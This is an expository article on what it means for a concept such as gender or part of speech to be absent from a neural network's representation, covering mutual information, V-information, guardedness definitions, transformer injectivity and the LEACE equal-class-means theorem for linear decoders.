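# Defining the absence of a concept in a neural representation, relative to a class of decoders

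## What it means to say a concept is absent

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into one or more vectors at each layer. Researchers study what information about the input these vectors hold, and sometimes they want to claim that certain information is absent. For example, they may want to claim that the vector for a job applicant's biography holds nothing about the applicant's gender, or that a certain layer keeps no trace of which words are nouns. Such claims come up in work on fairness, privacy and interpretability (the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internals). Because a vector is a list of numbers without labels, "there is no gender in here" could mean several things, and in practice one of them can be true while another is false.

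The absence of a concept is usually defined in terms of prediction. Suppose we draw an input at random and give its vector to someone who hasn't seen the input. The concept is absent if they can't guess it any better than a person who has seen nothing at all. This definition depends on who does the guessing, what tools they have, and what counts as a good guess, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in specifying these.

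### Representations, decoders and bits

X denotes the representation, the vector that a network computes from an input at a given layer, and Z denotes the concept, a labelled property of the input such as gender or part of speech. Since the input is random, X and Z are random variables that vary together. A decoder is a function that predicts Z from X. Much of the literature calls it a probe, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls it a "decoding probe" because a probe can also predict X from Z. *What is Missing?* (2026) uses a similar phrase in a different sense, to discuss neurons that become active when a concept is missing from the input. Such a neuron carries information about the concept, so the concept is present in the sense used here.

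A loss puts a number on how bad a prediction was. The simplest loss counts errors. Log loss is finer: the decoder outputs a probability for each value of Z and pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. A decoder that gave the truth 0.9 pays 0.15 bits, and one that gave it 0.1 pays 3.3 bits. For any loss there is a trivial loss, the lowest expected loss available to a decoder that ignores X. Under log loss the trivial loss equals the entropy of Z,

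H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a yes-or-no property that one input in ten has. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) is the lowest expected log loss once the decoder may look at X and may be any function at all. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

Suppose men and women each wrote half of the biographies, and each vector makes one gender 90 per cent likely for the author. Knowing the vector then reduces uncertainty about the author's gender from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

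Nobody can compute H(Z | X) directly for a real network, since that would take the true probabilities. What a researcher has is one trained decoder and its loss. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, write that loss as H(Z | X) plus the decoder's own error, a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the decoder's probabilities lie from the true ones and that never falls below zero. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) takes the split one step further back, to the input S:

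expected log loss = H(Z | S) + [I(S; Z) − I(X; Z)] + the decoder's own error.

A decoder's expected cross-entropy loss in predicting a concept Z from a representation X has three parts: ambiguity in the input itself, information about Z that the network lost in computing X, and the decoder's failure to use the information that remains in X. An experiment with a decoder measures only their sum. If the loss is below the entropy H(Z), X must carry information about Z, because H(Z) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information I(X; Z). A high loss is much weaker evidence that X lacks this information, since the decoder may be failing to use it.

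### Encoded, decodable, used

Saying that a layer "has" a concept may mean that its vector carries information about the concept, that a certain kind of decoder can recover it, or that the network uses it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines all three in an audit of a benchmark for recognising the intent of drones. A representation X encodes a concept Z if their mutual information, I(X; Z), exceeds some positive number δ. A family of decoders decodes Z if at least one member has an expected loss below a tolerance ε. A classifier uses Z if intervening to change the value of Z changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

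The second definition cannot yet support claims of absence, because its error threshold is absolute. If one biography in a hundred belongs to a surgeon, a decoder that always answers "not a surgeon" is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so it meets a 5 per cent tolerance even when the vectors are pure noise. To fix this, Z should count as decodable only if some decoder that reads X achieves a lower loss than the trivial loss, which is the lowest loss possible for decoders that ignore X.

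Encoding doesn't imply decodability. Su and Zhang argue this using a normally distributed number and its square, but their proof subtracts a discrete entropy from a continuous one, and the mutual information in their example is actually infinite. A discrete example makes the same point. Let Z be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let X = Z². Then X determines the size of Z but not its sign, so it carries 1 of Z's 2 bits. If decoders are scored by squared error, the best guess is 0 whether X is 1 or 4, because Z is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best guess without X is also 0, so no decoder beats the trivial loss, even though X carries half of the information about Z. Under log loss, a decoder that uses X can gain the full bit. Whether a concept counts as absent therefore depends on the loss as well as on the class of decoders.

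A concept can be decodable from a representation even if the network does not use it. For example, if a vector has two independent coordinates and a classifier uses only the second, a decoder can still read the first. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in trained vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count with high accuracy from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet patching those vectors (swapping in vectors from a different run) no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, patching did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. The middle-layer vectors may hold the count in a form the probes could not read, or they may hold an intermediate signal from which later layers compute the count.

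Language models show the same gap between encoding information and using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and observed the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe can perform well on information that is not important to the task. A claim that a concept is absent denies that it is encoded or decodable, so showing that a network does not use the concept is not evidence for that claim.

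### The strictest definition

The most demanding way to deny encoding is to require that X and Z be statistically independent: for every set A of vectors and every value z,

P(X in A and Z = z) = P(X in A) · P(Z = z).

A concept Z is absent from a representation X relative to all possible decoders exactly when I(X; Z) = 0, which means that X has the same distribution for every value of Z. For the biographies, the vectors from women and the vectors from men would need the same density at every point, and therefore the same centre and spread. Observing X would then leave the probability of each value of Z unchanged, so X would not help a decoder predict Z under any loss.

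When Z has two equally common values there is a further equivalent form, in terms of plain accuracy. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of X for the two values. The best possible decoder picks whichever density is larger at the vector it sees, and its accuracy is ½ ∫ max(p₀, p₁). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their distance apart, so the integral comes to 1 + ½ ∫ |p₀ − p₁|. The quantity ½ ∫ |p₀ − p₁| is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV for short, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Hence

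best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

If the representation is independent of the concept, TV is 0 and the best possible accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. TV is 0.1 if the best possible decoder is 55 per cent accurate.

When the classes are uneven, accuracy at the base rate does not establish that X and Z are independent. Suppose one input in ten has the property, and knowing X changes that probability to 5 per cent for half of the inputs and 15 per cent for the other half. The best guess is "no" for every input, with or without X, so accuracy stays at 90 per cent even though X carries about 0.02 bits of information about Z.

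What makes the strict definition attractive is that it is final. Suppose someone computes anything at all from X, with as much machinery as they like but no further access to the input. The *data processing inequality* guarantees that the result carries no more information about Z than X did:

I(g(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z) for every function g.

If the right side is zero, so is the left, and no later layer or outside attacker with only X can do better than guess. For example, in a language model that processes text from left to right, the vector at the first word depends only on that word, so a property determined by a coin flip later in the sentence is strictly absent from it. Some erasure methods, which alter X after the network has computed it, are also designed to achieve full independence. Problems arise with the vectors that a trained network produces by itself after processing the whole input.

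### Why networks rarely meet it

The data processing inequality also applies to the network, since X is a function of the input S. So I(X; Z) can't exceed I(S; Z), which means the network can't add information about the concept. It can lose information by mapping different inputs to the same vector. If the network is injective, meaning that different inputs always get different vectors, it loses none. An injective map has an inverse on the vectors it produces, so S is also a function of X. The inequality then gives I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) as well, so the two are equal.

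A representation is independent of Z only if, among the inputs that map to each vector, the values of Z occur in the same proportions as in the data at large. If Z is gender, for example, women's and men's biographies would have to produce each vector at the same rate. In an injective network, each vector comes from a single input, so if that input makes the author's gender plain, the vector does too.

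In a 2020 paper on probing, Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, a language model then in wide use, never gives the same vector to two different words in context. They reasoned that because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, the chance of a coincidence is "infinitesimally small". This argument is a heuristic, not a proof, and it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If the assumption holds, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach a researcher about the language but nothing about BERT. They recommended using the strongest probe available, since a stronger probe gives a tighter bound on the mutual information.

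Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They trained multilayer networks as probes for part of speech in eleven languages, once on BERT's vectors and once on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors, because each BERT vector determines its word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the required functions from finite data. They concluded that researchers should formalise "ease of extraction", but did not attempt this themselves.

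*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, no two prompts share a final-layer vector at their last token in a decoder-only transformer, the left-to-right design behind the GPT and Llama models. The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, components that are real-analytic functions (smooth enough to equal a convergent power series near every point), initial parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. BERT is not a decoder-only transformer, so the uniqueness of its vectors remains an assumption.

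For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a density misses with probability one. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, it is enough to switch off all the layers and give those tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can be made to attend to the first mismatch. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the exceptional sets for all pairs together still have measure zero. A gradient step in training can reshape a parameter distribution that has a density, but it cannot concentrate that distribution on a set of measure zero.

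This is consistent with many parts of a transformer being lossy. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that these models are not invertible as maps on arbitrary vectors, but can be invertible on token sequences, which are a tiny, discrete subset of the possible inputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions by comparing the last-token vectors of every pair among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion comparisons). No two vectors coincided in any model or layer they tested. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to the ten prompts with the closest vectors. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. These searches cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, so they support the theorem but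 cannot confirm it.

The SIPIT algorithm reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, using the tokens already recovered and running candidates for the next one through the model until a candidate reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method for future work.

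How much of this carries over to models as engineers build them? The idealisation has gaps, and von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, is candid about them. He extends the result to each layer separately and to other smooth optimisers such as Adam, but gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice, fall outside the proof. In computer arithmetic parameters sit on a finite grid, where "measure zero" loses its force. His tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models found no collisions in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number, mostly in deep layers, with activations rounded to 4 bits. (Nikolaou and colleagues saw none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which leaves the vectors themselves on a much finer grid.)

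These gaps are seldom enough to make a concept strictly absent, though. Merging a few prompts removes only a little information about Z, and only if those prompts differ in Z. For the representation to be independent of Z, merging would have to be widespread, with the same distribution of Z in every group of merged prompts. If a left-to-right language model has read a biography with the word "she" in every sentence, some function could almost certainly recover the author's gender from the last-token vector. In the decomposition of log loss above, the bracketed term for what the network lost is then close to zero, and almost all of a probe's loss beyond what the text's ambiguity accounts for is the probe's own error.

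### Why the decoders need a name

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics behind Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that the search for concepts in vectors was confused from the start, but reject the goal of measuring mutual information. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information assumes unlimited computation, including whatever is needed to break the cipher. For the same reason, a table that assigns every sentence its own integer matches BERT on every property, though the integers would be a poor representation of syntax. A network contributes by rearranging the information in its input so that some properties are easy to read and others hard. *Before the Choice* (2026) takes the same view of deterministic models in general: the hidden states hold no information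 that the full input lacked, and the question is how the network organises that information.

Hewitt and colleagues restrict the decoders to a stated family, such as linear decoders, and measure how much information about the concept those decoders can extract from the representation. This quantity is called V-information. The choice of family is then a hypothesis about how the network stores the concept.

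The choice of decoder class can change whether a concept counts as absent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99 per cent when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". The two labellings are equivalent for an unrestricted decoder that knows whose turn it is, because it can convert one into the other, but linear decoders recover the black and white labels only partly. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. A claim of absence must specify all of these too.

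A claim that a concept is absent must also specify a class of decoders. If any function can be a decoder, the data processing inequality and injectivity almost settle the question for a decoder-only language model before any experiment, because the concept can be decoded from the vector whenever it can be decoded from the prompt. But the claim that no linear decoder beats a guess that ignores X can be true of one layer and false of the next, and researchers can test it.

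## Absence for a chosen class of decoders

Mutual information lets any function serve as the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) restricts the decoders to a class V instead, and later definitions of absence build on it.

### Decoders that can ignore the vector

A decoder in this theory has to work in two situations, with a vector and without one. Write ∅ for the empty input. A decoder f turns each vector x, and also ∅, into a probability distribution over the values of Z, so that f[x](z) is the probability it gives to z after seeing x, and f[∅](z) the probability it gives to z after seeing nothing. Let Ω be the set of all such functions. A class V is some subset of Ω, and Xu and colleagues call it a *predictive family* if it meets a condition named *optional ignorance*:

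for every f in V and every distribution P that f can output, V also contains a decoder that outputs P for every x and for ∅.

If some decoder in V gives a certain answer for one vector, another decoder in V gives that same answer for every vector. Logistic regression meets this condition because, with all weights at zero, the bias alone determines the output and can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), most neural models meet it too, provided fine-tuning can change all their parameters.

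Without this condition, giving a decoder the vector could increase its expected loss. Suppose V contains just one decoder for a yes-or-no concept with equally common values. The decoder outputs ½ when given ∅, but when given a vector it assigns probability 0.9 to whichever value matches the sign of the first coordinate. If that coordinate is unrelated to the concept, the decoder favors the right value half the time, and its expected loss rises from 1 bit without the vector to 1.74 bits with it. The "information" in X would then be −0.74 bits, which reflects the decoder's poor predictions, not the content of X. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the log loss of a single deterministic decoder can even be infinite, which leaves the subtraction undefined.

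### V-entropy and V-information

The definitions now follow the pattern of ordinary entropy, with V in place of "any function at all":

H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Z)]

H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Z)]

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the V-entropy, H_V(Z | X) is the conditional V-entropy, and their difference is the V-information from X to Z. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest loss that decoders in V can approach arbitrarily closely, whether or not any of them reaches it. The distinction matters for log-linear decoders, which compute softmax(Wx + b) and which Hewitt and colleagues used as V for all their probes. When such a decoder can separate two classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, which tends to 0 but never reaches it.

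Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is never negative. For any decoder in V that predicts from ∅, optional ignorance guarantees that V also contains a decoder that gives that same prediction for every vector, so V can approach any loss with X that it can approach without X.

V-information is also zero whenever X and Z are independent. For any decoder f in V and any fixed vector x, the output f[x] is a single distribution, and V contains a constant decoder that always outputs it. Because Z is independent of X, f's expected loss at x equals that constant decoder's expected loss, which is at least H_V(Z). The average of f's loss over x is therefore also at least H_V(Z).

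When V is Ω, V-information equals mutual information, because Ω contains the decoder that outputs the true conditional probabilities, and no decoder has a lower expected log loss. At the other extreme, *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* considers a class that contains only constant decoders. These decoders ignore their input, so every concept is absent from every representation relative to this class. A claim of absence is therefore informative only to the extent that V contains decoders that could have found the concept.

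V-information describes the best decoder in V, which need not be the one trained or deployed. The same paper describes two systems that each have 1 bit of V-information, although one makes no errors in use and the other is wrong half the time. The definition also doesn't depend on the amount of training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) objects to this and proposes a measure that depends on how much data an agent has seen. Under regularity conditions, that measure converges to the V-information as the data grow without limit. In practice, researchers estimate I_V by training two models, one on X and one on an empty input, and taking the difference between their losses on held-out data.

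The arrow in I_V(X → Z) marks a direction because V-information, unlike I(X; Z), is not symmetric. For example, cryptographers rely on functions h that a computer can evaluate quickly but, as far as anyone knows, cannot invert quickly. If V contains everything computable in polynomial time, some decoder in V can compute h(X) from X, but decoders in V can recover very little about X from h(X). A claim that Z is absent from X concerns only the direction from X to Z.

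### When V-information bounds mutual information

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls V-information a lower bound on mutual information, while *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) states that it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Each is partly right, and the difference between them depends on one decoder.

Suppose V contains the constant decoder that outputs the true frequencies of the values of Z. No decoder without access to X has a lower log loss, so H_V(Z) = H(Z). Searching V instead of Ω can only raise the best loss with X, so H_V(Z | X) ≥ H(Z | X). Subtracting gives

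I_V(X → Z) ≤ I(X; Z).

Belrose and colleagues assume that V contains all constant decoders, so their statement holds. Optional ignorance is a weaker assumption. It guarantees only the constant decoders whose output matches some output of a decoder in V, and the true frequencies may not be among those outputs.

The bound fails for a class of decoders from *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). These are log-linear decoders whose output is rounded to one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. Take δ = 0.9, let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X be a single number, also +1 or −1, that agrees with Z 60 per cent of the time. The mutual information is 0.03 bits. Without X, a decoder in this class must put 0.9 on one value and 0.1 on the other, so its loss is 1.74 bits, whereas assigning 0.5 to each would give a loss of 1 bit. With X, it can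 put 0.9 on the value that X indicates, for a loss of 1.42 bits. The V-information is therefore 0.32 bits, about ten times the mutual information, and nearly all of it comes from the inflated loss without X.

This defect can make a concept look more present than it is, but it can't produce a false finding of absence. If I_V = 0, the best loss with X equals H_V(Z), which is at least H(Z), so no decoder in V beats the true trivial loss.

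Regression is a second case where the size of the V-information can mislead, although a value of zero is still reliable. Suppose Z is a real number and each decoder outputs a normal distribution with variance ½ whose mean is a linear function of x plus an intercept. Xu and colleagues show that the V-information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) is then R² times the variance of Z, where R² is the fraction of that variance that linear regression on X explains. Changing the unit of Z from metres to centimetres multiplies the V-information by 10,000 but leaves the mutual information unchanged. If linear regression explains none of the variance, the V-information is zero in either unit.

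### Two definitions of guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues turn V-information into a criterion for absence. Let h be a function that edits the representation, for example by deleting a direction from it. Then h *ε-guards* X against Z, relative to V, if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε.

If h changes nothing, the condition applies to the vectors as the network produced them. (They also define a version that uses accuracy instead of log loss.) The condition compares the decoder's loss with the loss achievable without X, so it avoids the problem that rare concepts cause for Su and Zhang's fixed tolerance.

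In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) apply the same inequality to datasets, to test whether an input, or some feature of it, has any usable information about a label. They set ε to 0.01 bits because an estimate can come out slightly above zero when the true value is zero. One of their tests uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the words that the two sentences share and tested whether T5-base, a mid-sized language model, could still learn anything about the label. Those words gave 0.289 bits, compared with 0.969 for the full text. The claim of absence failed because 0.289 is far above ε.

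A tolerance of 0.01 bits is less strict than it looks. For a yes-or-no concept with balanced values, a well-calibrated decoder that assigns 56 per cent probability to every guess gains about 0.01 bits. For a concept present in one input in a hundred, the entropy H(Z) is only 0.08 bits, so 0.01 bits is an eighth of that total. It therefore makes sense to report ε next to H(Z).

The definition that Belrose and colleagues give has no tolerance, and it covers many losses at once. Their decoders output a score for each value of Z, and a loss function L turns the scores and the true value into a penalty. V is a class of decoders that contains all constants, and 𝔏 is a set of losses. They say that X (V, 𝔏)-guards Z if, for every L in 𝔏, X is among the worst possible vectors for predicting Z. That is, X attains the maximum, over all random vectors X′ with a finite mean and any relationship to Z,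 of

B(X′) = inf over f in V of E[L(f(X′), Z)].

This condition is equivalent to "no decoder beats the trivial loss", even though it compares X with every alternative vector. Let L_τ be the trivial loss. For every X′ we have B(X′) ≤ L_τ, because V contains the constant decoders, which work equally well on any vector. For the vector that is always zero we have B(0) = L_τ, because every decoder gives a constant answer on it. So the maximum of B is L_τ, and X attains it if and only if no decoder in V does better on X than L_τ. The proof doesn't depend on linearity or on any property of the loss.

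If 𝔏 contains only log loss, then L_τ is H_V(Z) and B(X) is H_V(Z | X), so guardedness means that I_V(X → Z) = 0. In Ravfogel and colleagues' terms, X is then ε-guarded for every ε above zero.

A larger 𝔏 makes a stronger claim in principle, because absence under one loss may not imply absence under another, as the earlier example of a number and its square showed. Belrose and colleagues define linear guardedness with V as all linear decoders Wx + b and 𝔏 as all non-negative losses that are convex in the scores. With these choices, guardedness under log loss implies guardedness under every loss in 𝔏, because it requires the class means to be equal, and equal class means are sufficient for every such loss.

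### Larger and smaller classes

Let U be a class of decoders and V a subset of U, both containing all the constant decoders. If Z is absent relative to U, it is also absent relative to V. The two classes have the same trivial loss, since that depends only on the constants, and no decoder in V achieves a lower loss because every decoder in V is also in U. The result also holds with a tolerance: I_V ≤ I_U, so ε-guardedness against U implies ε-guardedness against V. If a concept has been shown to be absent relative to a family of neural decoders that includes the linear ones, the linear ones don't need to be tested separately.

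The condition about constants is needed because removing good constants from a class can make a concept appear present. Let V be the earlier class of rounded decoders, which can output only 0.9 or 0.1, and let U be V with all the constant decoders added. Suppose again that X agrees with Z 60 per cent of the time. In U the best option is to ignore X and output ½, for a loss of 1 bit, since following X gives a loss of 1.42 bits. Hence I_U = 0 and the concept is absent for the larger class, yet I_V is 0.32 bits.

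The converse is false. A concept can be absent for a small class of decoders and perfectly decodable for a slightly larger class, as an example with only four points shows.

### Four points in a plane

Let X = (x₁, x₂) take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) with equal probability, and let Z be the sign of the product x₁x₂. Z is + at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and − at the other two points. Each value of Z has probability ½, so H(Z) = 1 bit. X determines Z, so H(Z | X) = 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a concept with two values.

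Now let V be the log-linear decoders. Each has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and gives + the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Write ℓ(t) = log₂(1 + eᵗ). The decoder's log loss is ℓ(−s) when Z is + and ℓ(s) when Z is −. With a = w₁ + w₂ and c = w₁ − w₂, the scores at the two + points are b + a and b − a, and at the two − points they are b + c and b − c. The expected loss is therefore

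¼ [ℓ(−b − a) + ℓ(−b + a) + ℓ(b + c) + ℓ(b − c)].

The function ℓ is convex, so the average of its values at two points is at least its value at the midpoint. Applied to the first pair of terms and then to the second, this gives

expected loss ≥ ½ [ℓ(−b) + ℓ(b)] ≥ ℓ(0) = 1 bit.

No log-linear decoder achieves a loss below 1 bit, and a decoder without X already achieves 1 bit by answering ½, so the V-information is exactly 0. Weights that raise the score for + at (1, 1) lower it at (−1, −1), so the decoder loses at least as much at the second point as it gains at the first.

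If the decoders also receive a third coordinate, the product x₁x₂, then a decoder with weight w on it and zero on the other two has a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−w)) bits, which is below 0.01 at w = 5 and tends to 0 as w grows. The log-linear V-information therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit, so adding this one feature makes a wholly absent concept wholly readable.

The zero also depends on the four points being equally common. Ravfogel and colleagues draw a similar picture, with four clusters in the four quadrants, and note that whether the data are guarded depends on the density of X, which the drawing doesn't show. If the labels stay the same but (1, 1) comes up 40 per cent of the time and (−1, −1) only 10 per cent, the two values of Z remain equally common and X still determines Z. But a log-linear decoder can now use the fact that + is usually in the upper right, so the V-information rises to about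 0.17 bits.

### How computation creates V-information

We can say that adding the product feature enlarged V, because its members can now put weight on x₁x₂. We can also say that V stayed the same and the representation changed from (x₁, x₂) to t(X) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). Under the second description, t(X) has more V-information about Z than X does, even though t(X) is a deterministic function of X. This cannot happen with mutual information.

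Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA encryption. Let X be an encrypted message, let Z be some label of its content, and let t be decryption. The plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with Z, as in the example from Hewitt and colleagues. But let V be a class of functions for processing ordinary language. Such a function can often predict the label from the plain text, and gets nowhere with the encrypted one:

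I_V(t(X) → Z) > I_V(X → Z) ≈ 0.

The "≈ 0" rests on an assumption, namely that nothing in V can break the cipher.

The data processing inequality can fail for V because its proof relies on a decoder that V may not contain. If a decoder f predicts Z from t(X) with a certain loss, then computing t(X) from X and applying f gives the same loss. So X is at least as useful as t(X), provided that the combined procedure "apply t, then f" is in V. If V is Ω, it always is. In the RSA example, the combined procedure would have to break the cipher, and V contains no function that does so. On the four points, it would have to multiply two coordinates, which no linear decoder can do.

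The data processing inequality fails because V is restricted, not because the loss is log loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves the inequality for any loss with a finite set of possible answers, as long as the decision rule can be any function. The inequality still holds for a restricted V if V contains "apply t, then f" for every f in V. Linear decoders meet this condition whenever t is linear, with or without a constant shift, since a linear function of a linear function is linear. Only a nonlinear step can therefore make an absent concept readable to a linear decoder; rotating, rescaling or projecting the representation can't.

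Writers describe this failure in conflicting ways. Xu and colleagues speak of "invalidating" the data processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) says that the gain from decryption violates it. Zhang and colleagues insist that nothing is violated, because a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Zhang and colleagues have the better of this, I(X; Z) being the quantity that the theorem is about, and decryption doesn't raise it. If V contains the constant decoder with the true frequencies, the two measures even fit into one chain:

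I_V(t(X) → Z) ≤ I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z).

Computing new features from X can raise the V-information about the concept, but never above the mutual information between X and the concept. For the four points, that limit is 1 bit, and the product feature reaches it.

Xu and colleagues value this behaviour because the measure rises when a network makes a label easier to read from an image. It also means that zero V-information at one layer puts no limit on V-information at the next, unless every decoder in V, applied after the step between the layers, is itself equivalent to a decoder in V. Belrose and colleagues mention the worst case, in which a representation stores the concept in a cryptographic form. Such a representation could determine Z completely and still count as guarded against every class of decoders that can't break the code.

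## Linear decoders and the equal-means condition

Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that a concept Z is absent from a representation X, relative to all linear decoders and all convex losses, if and only if the average of X is the same for every value of Z. A researcher can therefore check for absence relative to every linear decoder by comparing a few average vectors.

In the four-point example, the vectors of each class average to (0, 0), so we can tell that the concept is absent without computing a loss. When (1, 1) occurs 40 per cent of the time and (−1, −1) only 10 per cent, the average for + moves to (0.6, 0.6) while the average for − stays at (0, 0). That difference let a log-linear decoder gain 0.17 bits.

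### Five equivalent conditions

Suppose Z has k possible values, each with a positive probability p_j, and X has a finite mean μ. Write μ_j for the class mean, the average of X over inputs with Z = j, and write Z_j for the variable that is 1 when Z = j and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder computes k scores, WX + b, one for each value of Z. *LEACE* proves that these conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
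2. Under every convex loss, no linear decoder beats the trivial loss.
3. Every class mean μ_j equals μ.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every Z_j.
5. Every linear decoder has the same average scores for all values of Z.

Guardedness and the optimality of the trivial loss are equivalent for any class of decoders that contains the constants, as the previous section showed. The link between means and covariances takes one line:

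Cov(X_i, Z_j) = E[X_i Z_j] − p_j E[X_i] = p_j (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

Since p_j is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when coordinate i has the same average in class j as overall. A linear decoder's average scores in class j are Wμ_j + b, so equal class means give equal average scores. Conversely, each coordinate of X is a linear score, so if every linear score has the same average in every class, the class means are equal.

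The harder part is to connect the means to the losses.

### Equal means leave nothing to gain

This direction uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. Take any linear decoder and any loss L that is convex in the scores. Among the inputs with Z = j,

E[L(WX + b, j) | Z = j] ≥ L(Wμ_j + b, j).

In other words, replacing every vector with its class mean can only lower the expected loss. If all the class means equal μ, this replacement turns every input into the same vector, and the decoder outputs the constant Wμ + b. Averaging over the classes gives

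E[L(WX + b, Z)] ≥ Σ p_j L(Wμ + b, j) ≥ trivial loss.

The last step holds by the definition of the trivial loss, so no linear decoder beats it.

The argument requires a linear decoder, so that the average score is the score of the average vector, and a convex loss. Apart from equal class means, it assumes nothing about the distribution of X, so the classes can have different spreads and shapes, or not overlap at all.

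### No gain under log loss forces equal means

Proving the other direction requires only one loss, and *LEACE* uses log loss. The best constant decoder has W = 0 and b_j = ln p_j, so softmax returns the true frequencies. If this decoder is also the best linear decoder, no small change to the weights can lower the expected loss, so the gradient of the expected loss with respect to W is zero.

In nats, the derivative of log loss with respect to score j is the probability the decoder gives to j, minus Z_j. For the constant decoder that is p_j − Z_j. The score changes with its weights at the rate X, so the gradient for those weights is

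E[(p_j − Z_j) X] = p_j μ − p_j μ_j = p_j (μ − μ_j).

If some class mean μ_j differs from μ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step in the direction μ_j − μ brings the loss below the trivial loss. So if no log-linear decoder beats the trivial loss, all the class means are equal. By the Jensen argument, no linear decoder can then improve on the trivial loss under any other convex loss either.

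The lemma in *LEACE* also covers other losses with bounded partial derivatives, provided that the derivative with respect to a wrong value's score is never zero and doesn't depend on which other value is the true one. The hinge loss, which linear support vector machines minimise, doesn't qualify. In the earlier example, one input in ten has the concept, and X is +1 when the probability of having it is 15 per cent and −1 when it is 5 per cent. The hinge loss for a score s is max(0, 1 − s) if the input has the concept and max(0, 1 + s) if it doesn't. The concept is unlikely at either value of X, so the best score is always −1 and no decoder beats that constant. Yet X averages 0.5 for inputs with the concept and −0.06 for the others, and a log-linear decoder gains 0.02 bits. For a rare concept, failure to beat a constant is therefore weaker evidence of absence under the hinge loss than under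 log loss.

The theorem is exact and has no tolerance, but we can estimate what a small difference in means is worth. If Z has two equally common values and Σ is the covariance matrix of X, expanding log loss to second order around the constant decoder gives

I_V(X → Z) ≈ 0.18 (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀) bits.

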